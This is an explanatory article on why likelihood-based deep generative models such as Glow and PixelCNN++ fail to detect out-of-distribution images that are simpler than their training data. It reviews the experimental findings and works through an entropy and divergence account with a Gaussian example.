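# Why deep generative models miss anomalies that are simpler than the normal data

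## How a generative model is used to detect anomalies

Anomaly detection is the task of finding observations that do not fit with the rest of the data. Banks use it to screen card payments, factories to find damaged parts, and doctors to check test results. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) loosely defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality", then makes the definition exact with probability theory. Normal data follows some probability density, which is high where such data is common and low where it is rare. An anomaly is any point where that density is at or below a chosen threshold. Much of the machine-learning literature calls normal data in-distribution and anomalies out-of-distribution (OOD).

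The true density is almost never available, but a generative model can estimate it from examples. A generative model is a statistical model of the data as a whole. One can draw new samples from it and, with most types, compute the density at any given input. Deep generative models use neural networks and can model photographs. They often assign a higher density to simple, unfamiliar images than to images like those in their training data, even though their ability to model photographs should make them good anomaly detectors for images.

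### Bishop's threshold

The idea goes back to the early 1990s. One obstacle to using neural networks in industry at the time was the difficulty of showing that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. Inputs unlike the training data were one likely source of error. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) proposed a way to measure how novel an input is, studied how novelty relates to the reliability of the network's output, and tested the procedure on a system for monitoring oil flow in multi-phase pipelines, which carry oil along with water or gas.

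To detect anomalies with a generative model, one fits a density to the training inputs, chooses a threshold, and flags every input whose density does not exceed it. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) describe the usual way to set the threshold, which is to make the region above it hold a fixed share of the normal data, such as 95%. For a standard Gaussian in one dimension, about 95% of the probability lies between −1.96 and 1.96, and the density at those two points is 0.058, so the threshold is 0.058. This threshold falsely flags about one normal input in twenty.

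Roberts and Tarassenko (1994) took a similar approach to Bishop's in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the normal states of a system and used it to find epileptic seizures in a medical recording.

Why should low density be the right criterion, though? Bishop's justification needs an assumption about the anomalies. Suppose a fraction α of all inputs are anomalies with density p_out(x), and the rest are normal with density p(x). By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given x is an anomaly is

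α p_out(x) / [α p_out(x) + (1 − α) p(x)]

If anomalies fall uniformly over the input space, p_out(x) is constant, so the probability that x is an anomaly rises as p(x) falls, and a threshold on p(x) is equivalent to a threshold on that probability. With the Gaussian above, anomalies spread evenly between −5 and 5, and α = 0.01, an input at 0 has a 0.25% chance of being an anomaly, an input at 3 has about a 19% chance, and an input at 4 has an 88% chance. This result depends on the assumption that anomalies are uniform. Le Lan and Dinh therefore describe the method as a disguised ratio of two densities, where the denominator is a uniform density that represents a guess about where anomalies will appear.

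Much of the method's appeal is that it needs no class labels on the normal data and no examples of anomalies. Ruff and colleagues point out that labelled anomalies often do not exist, and that those that do seldom cover every way something can go wrong. A classifier trained to separate known frauds from honest payments may well miss a new kind of fraud. A density model fitted to honest payments should in principle catch it, because the model only has to assign a low density to such rare payments. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) calls the strategy "rather obvious", provided that the model approximates the true density well enough.

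One common use of a generative model is to screen a classifier's inputs. A classifier that sorts images into ten classes will put any image into one of the ten, often with high confidence, and something as slight as rotating a digit can make it fail. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa et al., 2018) describes training a density model alongside the classifier and withholding the prediction when the input's density is too low, because the classifier probably had too few examples from that region to decide reliably. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) calls this novelty rejection and distinguishes it from ambiguity rejection, where the input is of a familiar kind but could belong to either of two classes.

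### Density, likelihood and code length

Integrating a density over a region gives the probability of that region. If a quantity is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.1, its density there is 10, which is too large to be a probability. The chance of a value between 0.02 and 0.03 is 10 × 0.01, or 0.1, and the chance of any single exact value is zero. So when a model gives an image a high density, we can infer little about how often such images occur unless we also know how large the surrounding region of similar images is.

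In anomaly detection, the likelihood of an input is the density that the trained model assigns to it. These densities are too extreme to handle directly, so researchers work with their logarithms. To compare images of different sizes, they divide the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood by the number of values in the image. The result is measured in bits per dimension, and a lower figure means a more likely image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Nalisnick and colleagues report 3.464 bits per dimension for one model on unseen images of the kind it was trained on. Over 3,072 values this comes to roughly 10,600 bits, so the likelihood is about 2 to the power −10,600. At this image size, a difference of just a tenth of a bit per dimension makes one image about 2³⁰⁷ times as likely as another.

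The unit is bits because a probability model can also serve as a code. An ideal code uses −log₂ P bits for an outcome of probability P, so likely outcomes get short descriptions. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255 and take 8 bits each when stored raw, so 3.464 bits per dimension corresponds to compressing the image to under half its size.

A model that fits a continuous density to whole-number pixel values could place infinitely narrow spikes on those values and raise its likelihood without limit. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, describe the standard remedy, dequantisation, which adds random noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value. The density then has to spread over the whole unit interval, and the average log-density over the noise becomes a lower bound on the log of a true probability.

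Entropy is the average number of bits that an ideal code needs for a draw from a distribution. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.47, because most tosses are no news. (For continuous data the corresponding quantity, differential entropy, can be negative: it is about −3.3 bits for the uniform density of 10 above.)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average extra code length that results from using a code built for the wrong distribution. Describing the biased coin with a code built for a fair one takes 1 bit per toss instead of 0.47, so the divergence is 0.53 bits. Swapping the two coins changes the divergence to 0.74 bits, because a fair coin is then described with a code built for the biased one.

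Training brings these quantities together. Deep generative models of the kind discussed here learn by maximum likelihood: an optimiser adjusts the network's parameters to make the average log-likelihood of the training data as high as possible, or, where that is out of reach, a lower bound on it. Write p_data for the true density, p for the model's and H for entropy. Then

KL(p_data ‖ p) = −(average of log p(x) over the data) − H(p_data)

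The entropy of the data does not depend on the model, so raising the average log-likelihood is the same as lowering the KL divergence from the data to the model. A model with zero divergence would match the true density.

This formula averages over normal data only. The density must integrate to one, which is supposed to keep it low elsewhere. Kirichenko and colleagues explain why one might expect this to work. A model cannot raise the likelihood of every possible image at once, so raising it for the training data must lower it for other images.

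### The model families

Bishop's rule works with any density, but a single Gaussian describes photographs very poorly. Four families of neural networks are now used instead.

Autoregressive models treat an image as a sequence of pixel values and predict each value given the ones before it. The exact log-likelihood of the image is the sum of the logs of these conditional probabilities: log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … Papers in this literature repeatedly use PixelCNN as the example.

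Normalizing flows turn an image x into a vector z of the same size by way of invertible layers, and arrange for z to follow a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of x follows from the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det dz/dx|

The first term is the density of the transformed point under the Gaussian. The second, the volume term, corrects for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes space around x. In this term, dz/dx is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and its determinant is the factor by which the transformation scales a small volume. For example, suppose a one-dimensional flow halves its input, so z = x/2. At x = 0, the Gaussian density is 0.399 and the volume factor is 0.5. The density of x is their product, 0.199, which matches the density at 0 of a Gaussian twice as wide.

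Computing a general determinant in 3,072 dimensions would take a lot of computation, and the well-known flows RealNVP and Glow avoid it with coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into two parts, a and b, and leaves a unchanged. A neural network computes a shift t(a) and a scale s(a) from a, and the layer replaces b with (b + t(a)) · exp(s(a)). Since a is unchanged, one can recompute t and s and undo the step. The log-determinant is the sum of the values of s. Anomaly detection researchers have studied flows more than the other families because a flow's likelihood is exact and splits into two terms that one can examine separately.

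A variational autoencoder (VAE) assumes that a short hidden code z lies behind each image. One network, the decoder, gives a distribution over images for each code. The density of an image would require an integral over all possible codes, which is out of reach, so a second network, the encoder, proposes a distribution q(z | x) over the codes likely to have produced x. Training then maximises a lower bound:

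log p(x) ≥ (average of log p(x | z) over codes drawn from q) − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the decoder can reconstruct the image from its code. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution over codes is from a fixed prior p(z). A detector built on a VAE usually uses this bound, or a tighter estimate obtained by sampling, in place of the likelihood.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise. A fixed process mixes the data with Gaussian noise, x_t = α_t x + σ_t ε, where ε is the noise and t runs from 0 (nearly clean) to 1 (nearly pure noise). A network learns to predict ε from x_t. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) describes two ways to get a likelihood from this network. The first uses the squared error of the noise prediction, averaged over noise levels, which is the main part of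 a lower bound on log p(x), much as in a VAE. The second replaces the random process with an ordinary differential equation that has the same distribution at every time t. Solving this equation maps an input to a point in the Gaussian noise, and the input's log-likelihood is the log-density at that point plus the accumulated change of volume along the path. This is the continuous form of the change-of-variables formula, and it is exact up to the accuracy of the numerical solver.

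Generative adversarial networks (GANs) also produce convincing images, but Nalisnick and colleagues left them out of their tests because evaluating a GAN's likelihood was an open problem.

### How researchers measure detection

A detector in use needs a threshold, which one can set on held-out normal data to give an acceptable rate of false alarms. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, most papers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal input. For example, suppose the score is bits per dimension, two normal images score 3.2 and 3.6, and two anomalies score 3.5 and 4.0. The anomaly scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means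 that anomalies tend to score lower than normal inputs. Flipping the sign of the score would turn an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9, but one would need to know beforehand that the anomalies would score lower.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so Järve and colleagues could extend Bishop's justification to it. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that ranking inputs by the ratio p_out(x)/p(x) gives the best possible detection rate at every false-alarm rate. If p_out is constant, ranking by low density gives the same order, so no other score can have a higher AUROC.

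The experiments use a few public image sets. CIFAR-10 contains photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, such as dogs, horses and trucks, and CIFAR-100 is a companion set with a hundred classes. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains photographs of house numbers. All three sets consist of 32 by 32 colour images. FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and MNIST (handwritten digits) consist of 28 by 28 greyscale images, so each image has 784 values. CelebA contains celebrity faces, and ImageNet is a very large and varied collection of photographs. Researchers usually shrink the images in both sets, and Kirichenko and colleagues used ImageNet at 64 by 64.

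In the usual test, a model trains on one image dataset, then scores held-out images from that dataset and images of the same size from another. The standard pairs are CIFAR-10 with SVHN and FashionMNIST with MNIST, where the model trains on the first of each pair. Images from the second dataset count as anomalies because of what they depict. Ruff and colleagues call these semantic anomalies, and distinguish them from low-level ones such as a cut in a carpet's weave. They warn that semantic anomalies can be very close to normal data in raw pixels. For example, a dog may be closer to a cat with the same colouring than a cat of another breed is. This difficulty seems unlikely to arise between SVHN's house numbers and CIFAR-10's horses. Nalisnick and colleagues expected a model trained on CIFAR-10 to give SVHN the lower likelihood, but it gave SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10.

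## Simple images score higher than the training data

Nalisnick and colleagues ran their main tests on Glow, a normalizing flow that mixes image channels between its coupling layers with small invertible matrices (1 × 1 convolutions). They shrank it to fit on one graphics card and trained one copy on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST. The smaller network still modeled photographs well, reaching 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images, against 3.35 for the full-size Glow, and producing good samples. They then scored five kinds of image with each copy. The figures below are average bits per dimension (lower means more likely).

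| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Test images from the same dataset | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| The simpler dataset (SVHN or MNIST) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| One uniform shade (mid-grey or black) | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random values | 15.773 | 8.686 |

House-number images score better than CIFAR-10 test images by 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values of an image. An average house-number image takes about 7,300 bits to encode, against 10,600 for a CIFAR-10 test image. The model fit its training images only 240 bits better than its test images, so the house numbers, which it had never seen, also scored well above the training images. For FashionMNIST and MNIST, the gap is 1.125 bits per dimension, or about 880 bits over 784 values.

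A few extreme images could in principle produce such an average, so Nalisnick and colleagues plotted the log-likelihood of every image. They found that the whole SVHN distribution, and the whole MNIST distribution in the other experiment, is shifted higher than that of the normal data.

The last two rows of the table are the extremes. The CIFAR-10 model encodes a plain grey image in about a sixth of the bits it uses for a photograph. Constant images also often received the highest likelihood in earlier work on generative models. For random values, the model uses 15.773 bits each, almost twice the 8 bits that raw storage takes. A detector that thresholds this likelihood would easily catch static but would miss a blank frame from a faulty camera.

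### Other models, other datasets and the reverse direction

The result also holds for other pairs of datasets. A Glow model trained on CelebA's faces gave higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CelebA. One trained on ImageNet gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet, by a wide margin for SVHN and a modest one for the two CIFAR sets. RealNVP, an older flow model, behaved the same way.

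The effect also appears in models other than flows. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a PixelCNN and a VAE on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, and all four trained models gave higher likelihoods to a simpler dataset than to the one they were trained on. Neither type of model uses invertible layers, so a fault in the mathematics of those layers could not explain the effect in flows, PixelCNNs and VAEs alike.

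Nalisnick and colleagues also compared the two terms of Glow's likelihood. The density of the transformed image under the Gaussian was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as one would want, but the volume term was clearly higher for SVHN and outweighed this difference. Because the volume term seemed to be the cause, they built a version of Glow whose coupling layers shift values but never scale them, which makes the volume term the same for every input. SVHN still scored higher than the CIFAR-10 training images.

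The problem disappears when the datasets are swapped. A Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood than SVHN, and a Glow trained on MNIST gives FashionMNIST a lower likelihood than MNIST. The simpler dataset in each pair gets the higher likelihood whichever one the model trained on, so unfamiliarity alone does not raise an image's likelihood.

Nalisnick and colleagues also tested two simple remedies. The first was early stopping, which can help when a network gets worse late in training. They tracked the bits per dimension of both datasets, and SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training. The second was averaging over several networks, which is known to reduce overconfidence in classifiers. They suspected that a single Glow might be overconfident too, so they trained five from different random starting points and averaged their likelihoods, but the gap between the datasets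 barely changed.

### Independent reports

At least two other groups found the same problem around the same time, and Nalisnick and colleagues credit both. Choi and Jang (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, trained a standard Glow on CIFAR-10 for 250,000 steps and got an AUROC of 0.075 on SVHN. Their VAE trained on FashionMNIST reversed the ranking only mildly on MNIST, with an AUROC of 0.404. A VAE trained on MNIST and tested on FashionMNIST had an AUROC of 1.000.

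Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, came across the reversal while testing a way to train detectors on examples of outliers. Before any training on outliers, their density model, a refined version of PixelCNN called PixelCNN++, had an AUROC of 0.158 on SVHN. At the threshold needed to catch 95% of the house numbers, it also wrongly flagged 98.8% of the CIFAR-10 images.

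A year later, *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) repeated both standard pairs with PixelCNN++. The AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST was 0.089, with a standard error of 0.002 over ten independently trained models, so the reversal is not an accident of one training run. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Joan Serrà and colleagues) tested both Glow and PixelCNN++. The five measurements for CIFAR-10 against SVHN are close together, although they come from four groups using different code.

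| Measured by | Model trained on CIFAR-10 | AUROC on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and Jang | Glow | 0.075 |
| Serrà and colleagues | Glow | 0.083 |
| Serrà and colleagues | PixelCNN++ | 0.083 |
| Ren and colleagues | PixelCNN++ | 0.095 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | PixelCNN++ | 0.158 |

Choi and Jang also used an ensemble, but instead of taking a plain average, they subtracted the variance of the log-likelihood across the models from its mean, so that an input on which the models disagree gets a worse score. They reached an AUROC of 1.000 on SVHN. Ren and colleagues applied the same score to FashionMNIST and MNIST with five PixelCNN++ models and got only 0.221, which is better than 0.089 but still a reversed ranking.

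*Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) looks at the reversal pixel by pixel. For each pixel, PixelCNN++ outputs a mixture of bell-shaped curves over the possible values. The true value gets a high likelihood if one of the curves is centred near it, and a higher one if that curve is also narrow. When the model was trained on CIFAR-10, its predictions had smaller errors and narrower curves for SVHN's house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images. So the house numbers get a high likelihood because their pixels are easier to predict from the pixels before them.

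### Twelve datasets in order of likelihood

Comparing only two datasets makes it hard to tell what the higher-scoring images have in common, since SVHN differs from CIFAR-10 in subject, colour, sharpness and much else. Serrà and colleagues therefore scored twelve datasets with the same models. Most are public collections, including Omniglot (handwritten characters from many alphabets), FaceScrub (faces), TinyImageNet (a reduced ImageNet) and TrafficSign (German road signs). They made two sets themselves, Noise, in which every value is random, and Constant, in which each image is a single random colour. They resized all images to 32 by 32 pixels and copied greyscale images into all three colour channels.

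The table gives the results for models trained on CIFAR-10, ordered from the most likely dataset to the least. The second column is the average log-likelihood per value, where closer to zero means more likely. The next two columns give the AUROC of the raw likelihood. For the last column, Serrà and colleagues used no model and scored each image by its PNG file size, counting larger files as more anomalous.

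| Dataset | Log-likelihood, PixelCNN++ | AUROC, PixelCNN++ | AUROC, Glow | AUROC, PNG size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −0.25 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.000 |
| Omniglot | −0.43 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| MNIST | −0.55 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| FashionMNIST | −0.83 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| SVHN | −1.19 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.077 |
| CIFAR-10 (test) | −2.21 | 0.506 | 0.564 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | −2.27 | 0.526 | 0.582 | 0.483 |
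| CelebA | −2.42 | 0.624 | 0.621 | 0.414 |
| FaceScrub | −2.43 | 0.643 | 0.646 | 0.452 |
| TinyImageNet | −2.51 | 0.642 | 0.663 | 0.548 |
| TrafficSign | −2.51 | 0.599 | 0.609 | 0.356 |
| Noise | −8.22 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Blank images score highest, followed by three greyscale sets with large empty black backgrounds, then the house numbers of SVHN. Colourful photographs with busy backgrounds score near the bottom, and static scores lowest. SVHN is the standard example of the failure, but MNIST is a more severe one. Glow's AUROC on MNIST is 0.001, so almost every digit scores as more likely than almost every CIFAR-10 image. Static is the only dataset that the raw likelihood detects reliably. On the other photographic sets the AUROC is between 0.53 and 0.66, not much better than guessing, though CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are not wholly anomalous because they share some animal and vehicle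 classes with CIFAR-10.

To test complexity directly, Serrà and colleagues simplified the Noise images in steps. They divided each image into square blocks and replaced every block with its average colour, using blocks 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide. Blocks of width 1 leave the image unchanged, with 3,072 independent values, while a block of width 32 turns the whole image into one colour with three values. The likelihood under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 rose at every step. None of these images resembles an animal or a vehicle, so a growing likeness to the training data cannot explain the rise.

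They also measured the complexity of each image. The theoretical measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the image, but no algorithm can compute it. Any lossless compressor gives an upper bound, because the compressed file together with the decompressor is one such program. So they compressed the images with PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF, left out the file headers, and divided the compressed size by the number of values in the image to get a complexity in bits per dimension. Over the images of all the datasets, the correlation between this complexity and the log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST, depending on the model and the compressor. Squaring these correlations shows that a linear fit on compressed size accounts for 81% to 92% of the variation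 in log-likelihood for the CIFAR-10 models and 56% to 61% for the FashionMNIST models.

An image can look busy and still be simple in this sense. Hendrycks and colleagues tested PixelCNN++ on two kinds of noise that both look like static to a person. Detection was perfect for Gaussian noise, whose values vary continuously. For Rademacher noise, in which each value is randomly one of two, the AUROC was 0.442, slightly worse than chance. Rademacher noise needs only one bit per value, less than a photograph needs, so it is fairly simple by the measure of Serrà and colleagues.

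### Correlation and cause

Serrà and colleagues conclude that complexity is "the main culprit" for the failure, and they correct for it by subtracting each image's compressed size from its score. How far does a correlation of −0.9 support that conclusion?

PNG file size is a very crude quantity, but it reproduces most of the ranking. It gives an AUROC of 0.077 on SVHN, and the two trained networks give 0.083. If the likelihoods reflect the content of the images, there must be some other explanation for why file size alone gives nearly the same result.

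But much of the correlation comes from the ends of the range. When a sample includes both blank images and static, a straight line will fit it well almost regardless of what happens in between, where simpler images don't always score higher. Traffic signs (0.356 in the PNG column) and the faces in CelebA and FaceScrub all compress to smaller files than CIFAR-10 images. If complexity alone set the likelihood, all three would score as more likely than CIFAR-10, but they score as less likely, with AUROCs of about 0.6. So the likelihood also contains something besides complexity, and the natural guess is that it is a weak signal that these images are unfamiliar.

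A correlation with compressed size also cannot show which of several related properties raises the likelihood. Images that compress well tend to have large empty backgrounds and little contrast. For their FashionMNIST model, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between the log-likelihood and the share of zero-valued (black) pixels in an image, and they attribute the high scores to the background. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute them to the smaller variance of pixel values in the simpler datasets. Compressed size is related to both properties, so we would expect it to correlate strongly with the likelihood whether the cause is the background, the variance or simplicity itself.

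The block-averaging experiment is better evidence, because the researchers changed the images and measured the effect on likelihood. But averaging also reduces contrast. Random pixel values between 0 and 255 have a standard deviation of about 74. Averaging each 2 by 2 block halves that, and averaging all 1,024 pixels divides it by 32, to 2.3. By the last step, every image is close to the same mid-grey. Serrà and colleagues are right that the pooling factor is the only difference between the images, but that factor controls contrast as well as complexity.

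The two synthetic datasets happen to separate these properties. In Noise, every value is an independent draw from 0 to 255. In Constant, each colour channel gets one such draw, which every pixel repeats. Any single pixel therefore has the same distribution in both datasets, with the same mean and variance. Yet under PixelCNN++, Constant has the highest score in the table, −0.25, and Noise has the lowest, −8.22. The spread of individual pixel values cannot explain this difference, so it must come from how each pixel relates to its neighbours, which is also what a compressor exploits.

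The reverse test changes what an image shows while leaving its complexity nearly the same. Turning a photograph upside down, for example, barely changes its compressed size. When Choi and Jang did this to the CIFAR-10 test images, their Glow model distinguished the flipped images from the originals about as well as chance (AUROC 0.506). A VAE trained on MNIST did better with handwritten digits, reaching an AUROC of 0.819 for upside-down digits and 0.849 for mirrored ones. These results show that a likelihood can respond to unfamiliar content even when complexity is nearly equal. However, the two experiments used different models as well as different data, so they do not show why this happened for digits but not for photographs.

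Calling complexity the cause of a low likelihood is also close to circular, because a negative log-likelihood in bits is itself a compressed size. Serrà and colleagues therefore measured a correlation between the outputs of two compressors, and some of that correlation was guaranteed, since static takes more bits than a blank image under any competent compressor. It is more surprising that the training data changed the order of compressed sizes so little. Glow and PixelCNN++ were trained on CIFAR-10 alone, yet they still encode images of house numbers in fewer bits than CIFAR-10 images, much as PNG does without training on either.

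## How low entropy raises the average likelihood

One reason a model trained on photographs can encode house numbers in fewer bits is that, under any model, the average code length of a dataset is the entropy of the data plus the KL divergence from the data to the model. Only the divergence measures how badly the model fits. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, argued that anomalies with very low entropy can therefore score better than normal data, even when the model matches the normal data exactly.

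### Splitting the average into entropy and divergence

Write P for the distribution of the normal data, Q for the distribution of the anomalies, q for the density of Q and p, as before, for the density of the model. For any anomaly y,

log p(y) = log q(y) − log [q(y) / p(y)]

Now average both sides over draws from Q. The average of log q(y) is −H(Q), by the definition of entropy. The average of log [q(y) / p(y)] is KL(Q ‖ p), by the definition of KL divergence. So

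average of log p over Q = −KL(Q ‖ p) − H(Q)

For the normal data the average is −KL(P ‖ p) − H(P), the identity behind maximum-likelihood training, where H(P) is a constant. A detector compares two datasets, though, and their entropies may be very different. Subtracting one average from the other gives

(average over Q) − (average over P) = [H(P) − H(Q)] − [KL(Q ‖ p) − KL(P ‖ p)]

The anomalies score higher on average whenever the drop in entropy from P to Q is larger than the rise in divergence from the model. If the model is exact, KL(P ‖ p) is zero, so they score higher when H(P) − H(Q) exceeds KL(Q ‖ p).

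Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure either term. Entropy is hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions, and they left experiments to future work. Their argument about images relies on CIFAR-10 being far more complex than SVHN, and so presumably higher in entropy.

Published likelihoods allow a rough split of average code length into entropy and KL divergence. KL divergence is never negative, so a model's average code length for a dataset is never below the dataset's entropy, and a good model comes close to it. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) therefore estimates the entropy of text as the shortest average code length that any of its language models achieves. For images, Nalisnick and colleagues also trained a Glow on each of the simpler datasets, so their figures include the average code length of those images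 under a model trained on the same dataset. All figures below are in bits per dimension on test images.

| | CIFAR-10 and SVHN | FashionMNIST and MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Normal data, under a model of the normal data | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Anomalies, under a model of the anomalies | 2.057 | 1.262 |
| Estimated drop in entropy | 1.407 | 1.696 |
| Anomalies, under the model of the normal data | 2.389 | 1.833 |
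| Estimated divergence (extra cost of the wrong model) | 0.332 | 0.571 |
| Drop in entropy minus divergence | 1.075 | 1.125 |

The last row shows the measured gap in likelihood. The CIFAR-10 model encodes images of house numbers about 16% less efficiently than a model trained on them, or about 1,020 extra bits per image. This divergence lowers the anomalies' average likelihood, as it should, but on this estimate the difference in entropy is four times as large.

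These figures are estimates because the networks are imperfect. The true entropies are lower than the values used in the table, by unknown amounts, and the divergence is at least 0.332. Better training would make little difference. It can raise the average for normal data by at most KL(P ‖ p), and the full-size Glow, at 3.35 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, recovers only about 0.11 of the 1.075.

The identity also requires both distributions to have densities on the same region of image space. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that if the two kinds of image never overlapped, the divergence from an exact model would be infinite.

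### A worked example with two Gaussians

We can compute every term in a Gaussian example. Suppose the normal data follow a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, and the model has exactly that density. The anomalies follow a Gaussian with the same centre and half the standard deviation. This section uses natural logarithms, so code lengths are in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits).

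In each dimension, the model's log-density at x is −0.919 − x²/2. The average of x² is 1 for normal data and 0.25 for anomalies, so the average log-likelihood per dimension is −1.419 nats for normal data and −1.044 nats for anomalies, which is 0.375 nats higher.

The decomposition gives the same number. A Gaussian with standard deviation s has an entropy of ½ ln(2πe s²) per dimension, which is 1.419 for s = 1 and 0.726 for s = ½. The drop in entropy is ln 2, or 0.693. The divergence from the narrow Gaussian to the standard one is

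KL = −ln s − (1 − s²)/2

per dimension, which is 0.693 − 0.375 = 0.318 for s = ½. Subtracting 0.318 from 0.693 leaves 0.375. Over all 3,072 dimensions, the drop in entropy is 2,129 nats, the divergence is 977 nats, and the anomalies come out 1,152 nats ahead.

A divergence of 977 nats is large, but the anomalies would still score higher if it were larger. For anomalies with standard deviation s below 1, the entropy drops by −ln s per dimension, and the divergence is smaller than that drop by (1 − s²)/2 per dimension. With s = 0.01, the divergence is about 12,600 nats, and the anomalies still score 1,536 nats higher on average. Any Gaussian that is narrower than the standard one and has the same centre scores higher on average, however large the divergence.

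Moving the anomalies away from the centre lowers their average likelihood, because a shift of m in one dimension adds m²/2 to the divergence and leaves the entropy unchanged. To cancel their advantage of 0.375 per dimension, the anomalies with s = ½ would have to move by 0.866 in every dimension, a total distance of 48.

The example also reproduces the result of swapping the datasets. If the model has the density of the narrow Gaussian and the anomalies come from the wide one, the anomalies score 1.5 nats per dimension lower than the normal data. Likewise, a Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood than SVHN.

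### From the average to single pairs

An average can hide a lot of overlap, and AUROC depends on individual pairs. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem therefore added an argument, after their paper's publication, that turns failure on average into failure on most pairs. Draw a normal input X and an anomaly Y independently, and let Z = log p(Y) − log p(X). The mean of Z, written μ, is the gap derived above, and its variance σ² is the variance of log p(X) plus the variance of log p(Y). Chebyshev's inequality says that a random quantity lies k or more standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/k². If μ is positive, Z can only be zero or negative by falling at least μ/σ standard deviations below its mean, so

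P(Z > 0) ≥ 1 − σ²/μ²

AUROC counts the pairs in the correct order, so it is at most σ²/μ².

In the Gaussian example, the log-likelihood has a variance of 3,072/2 = 1,536 for normal data and 3,072/32 = 96 for anomalies. The difference between the two therefore has a variance of 1,632, or a standard deviation of about 40 nats, while the mean gap is 1,152 nats. Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance of the correct order to σ²/μ² = 0.0012, so the anomaly has the higher likelihood in at least 99.87% of pairs, and the AUROC is at most 0.0012. This bound is loose because the inequality holds for any distribution with a finite variance. A Chernoff bound, which uses the exact shape of the two Gaussians, shows that even a detector with no modelling error has a chance below 10⁻²⁹⁷ of ranking a pair correctly.

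The mean gap grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, d, but the spread grows only with the square root of d, so σ²/μ² falls as 3.78/d. The inequality therefore guarantees a reversal in at least 62% of pairs for 10 dimensions and at least 96% for 100. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) reports a similar synthetic experiment, in which detection by likelihood gets worse as the dimension grows.

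Real images vary far more than these Gaussians do. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem note that σ²/μ² need not be small, and for CIFAR-10 and SVHN it probably isn't. An AUROC of about 0.08 would result if Z were bell-shaped with a mean 1.4 standard deviations above zero. At that distance, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees a reversal in only about half of all pairs. Some photographs are nearly blank and some house numbers are cluttered, so their likelihoods overlap. The argument shows that near-total reversal is possible, but one still has to measure its extent for each pair of datasets.

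### The typical set

In the Gaussian example, the model gives the anomalies a higher density than its own training data but never generates them, because its samples lie about twice as far from the centre. The squared distance of a normal draw from the centre is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so the distance itself is close to √3,072, or 55.4, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. Anomalies lie near 27.7. The log-density falls by r²/2 between the centre and a point at distance r, so a typical normal draw is 1,536 nats below the peak and a typical anomaly only 384, which again leaves a difference of 1,152.

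The density is highest at the centre, but there is very little space there. Halving the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions divides its volume by 2³⁰⁷², or e²¹²⁹. The density is e¹¹⁵² times higher at the anomalies' radius than at the normal radius, but this offsets only part of the loss in volume. A normal draw therefore has a chance of roughly e⁻⁹⁷⁷ of landing as close to the centre as the anomalies do. In the worked example, 2,129 is the drop in entropy, which is the logarithm of how many times smaller the anomalies' region is, and 977 is the divergence, which measures how rarely the model would generate a point in that region.

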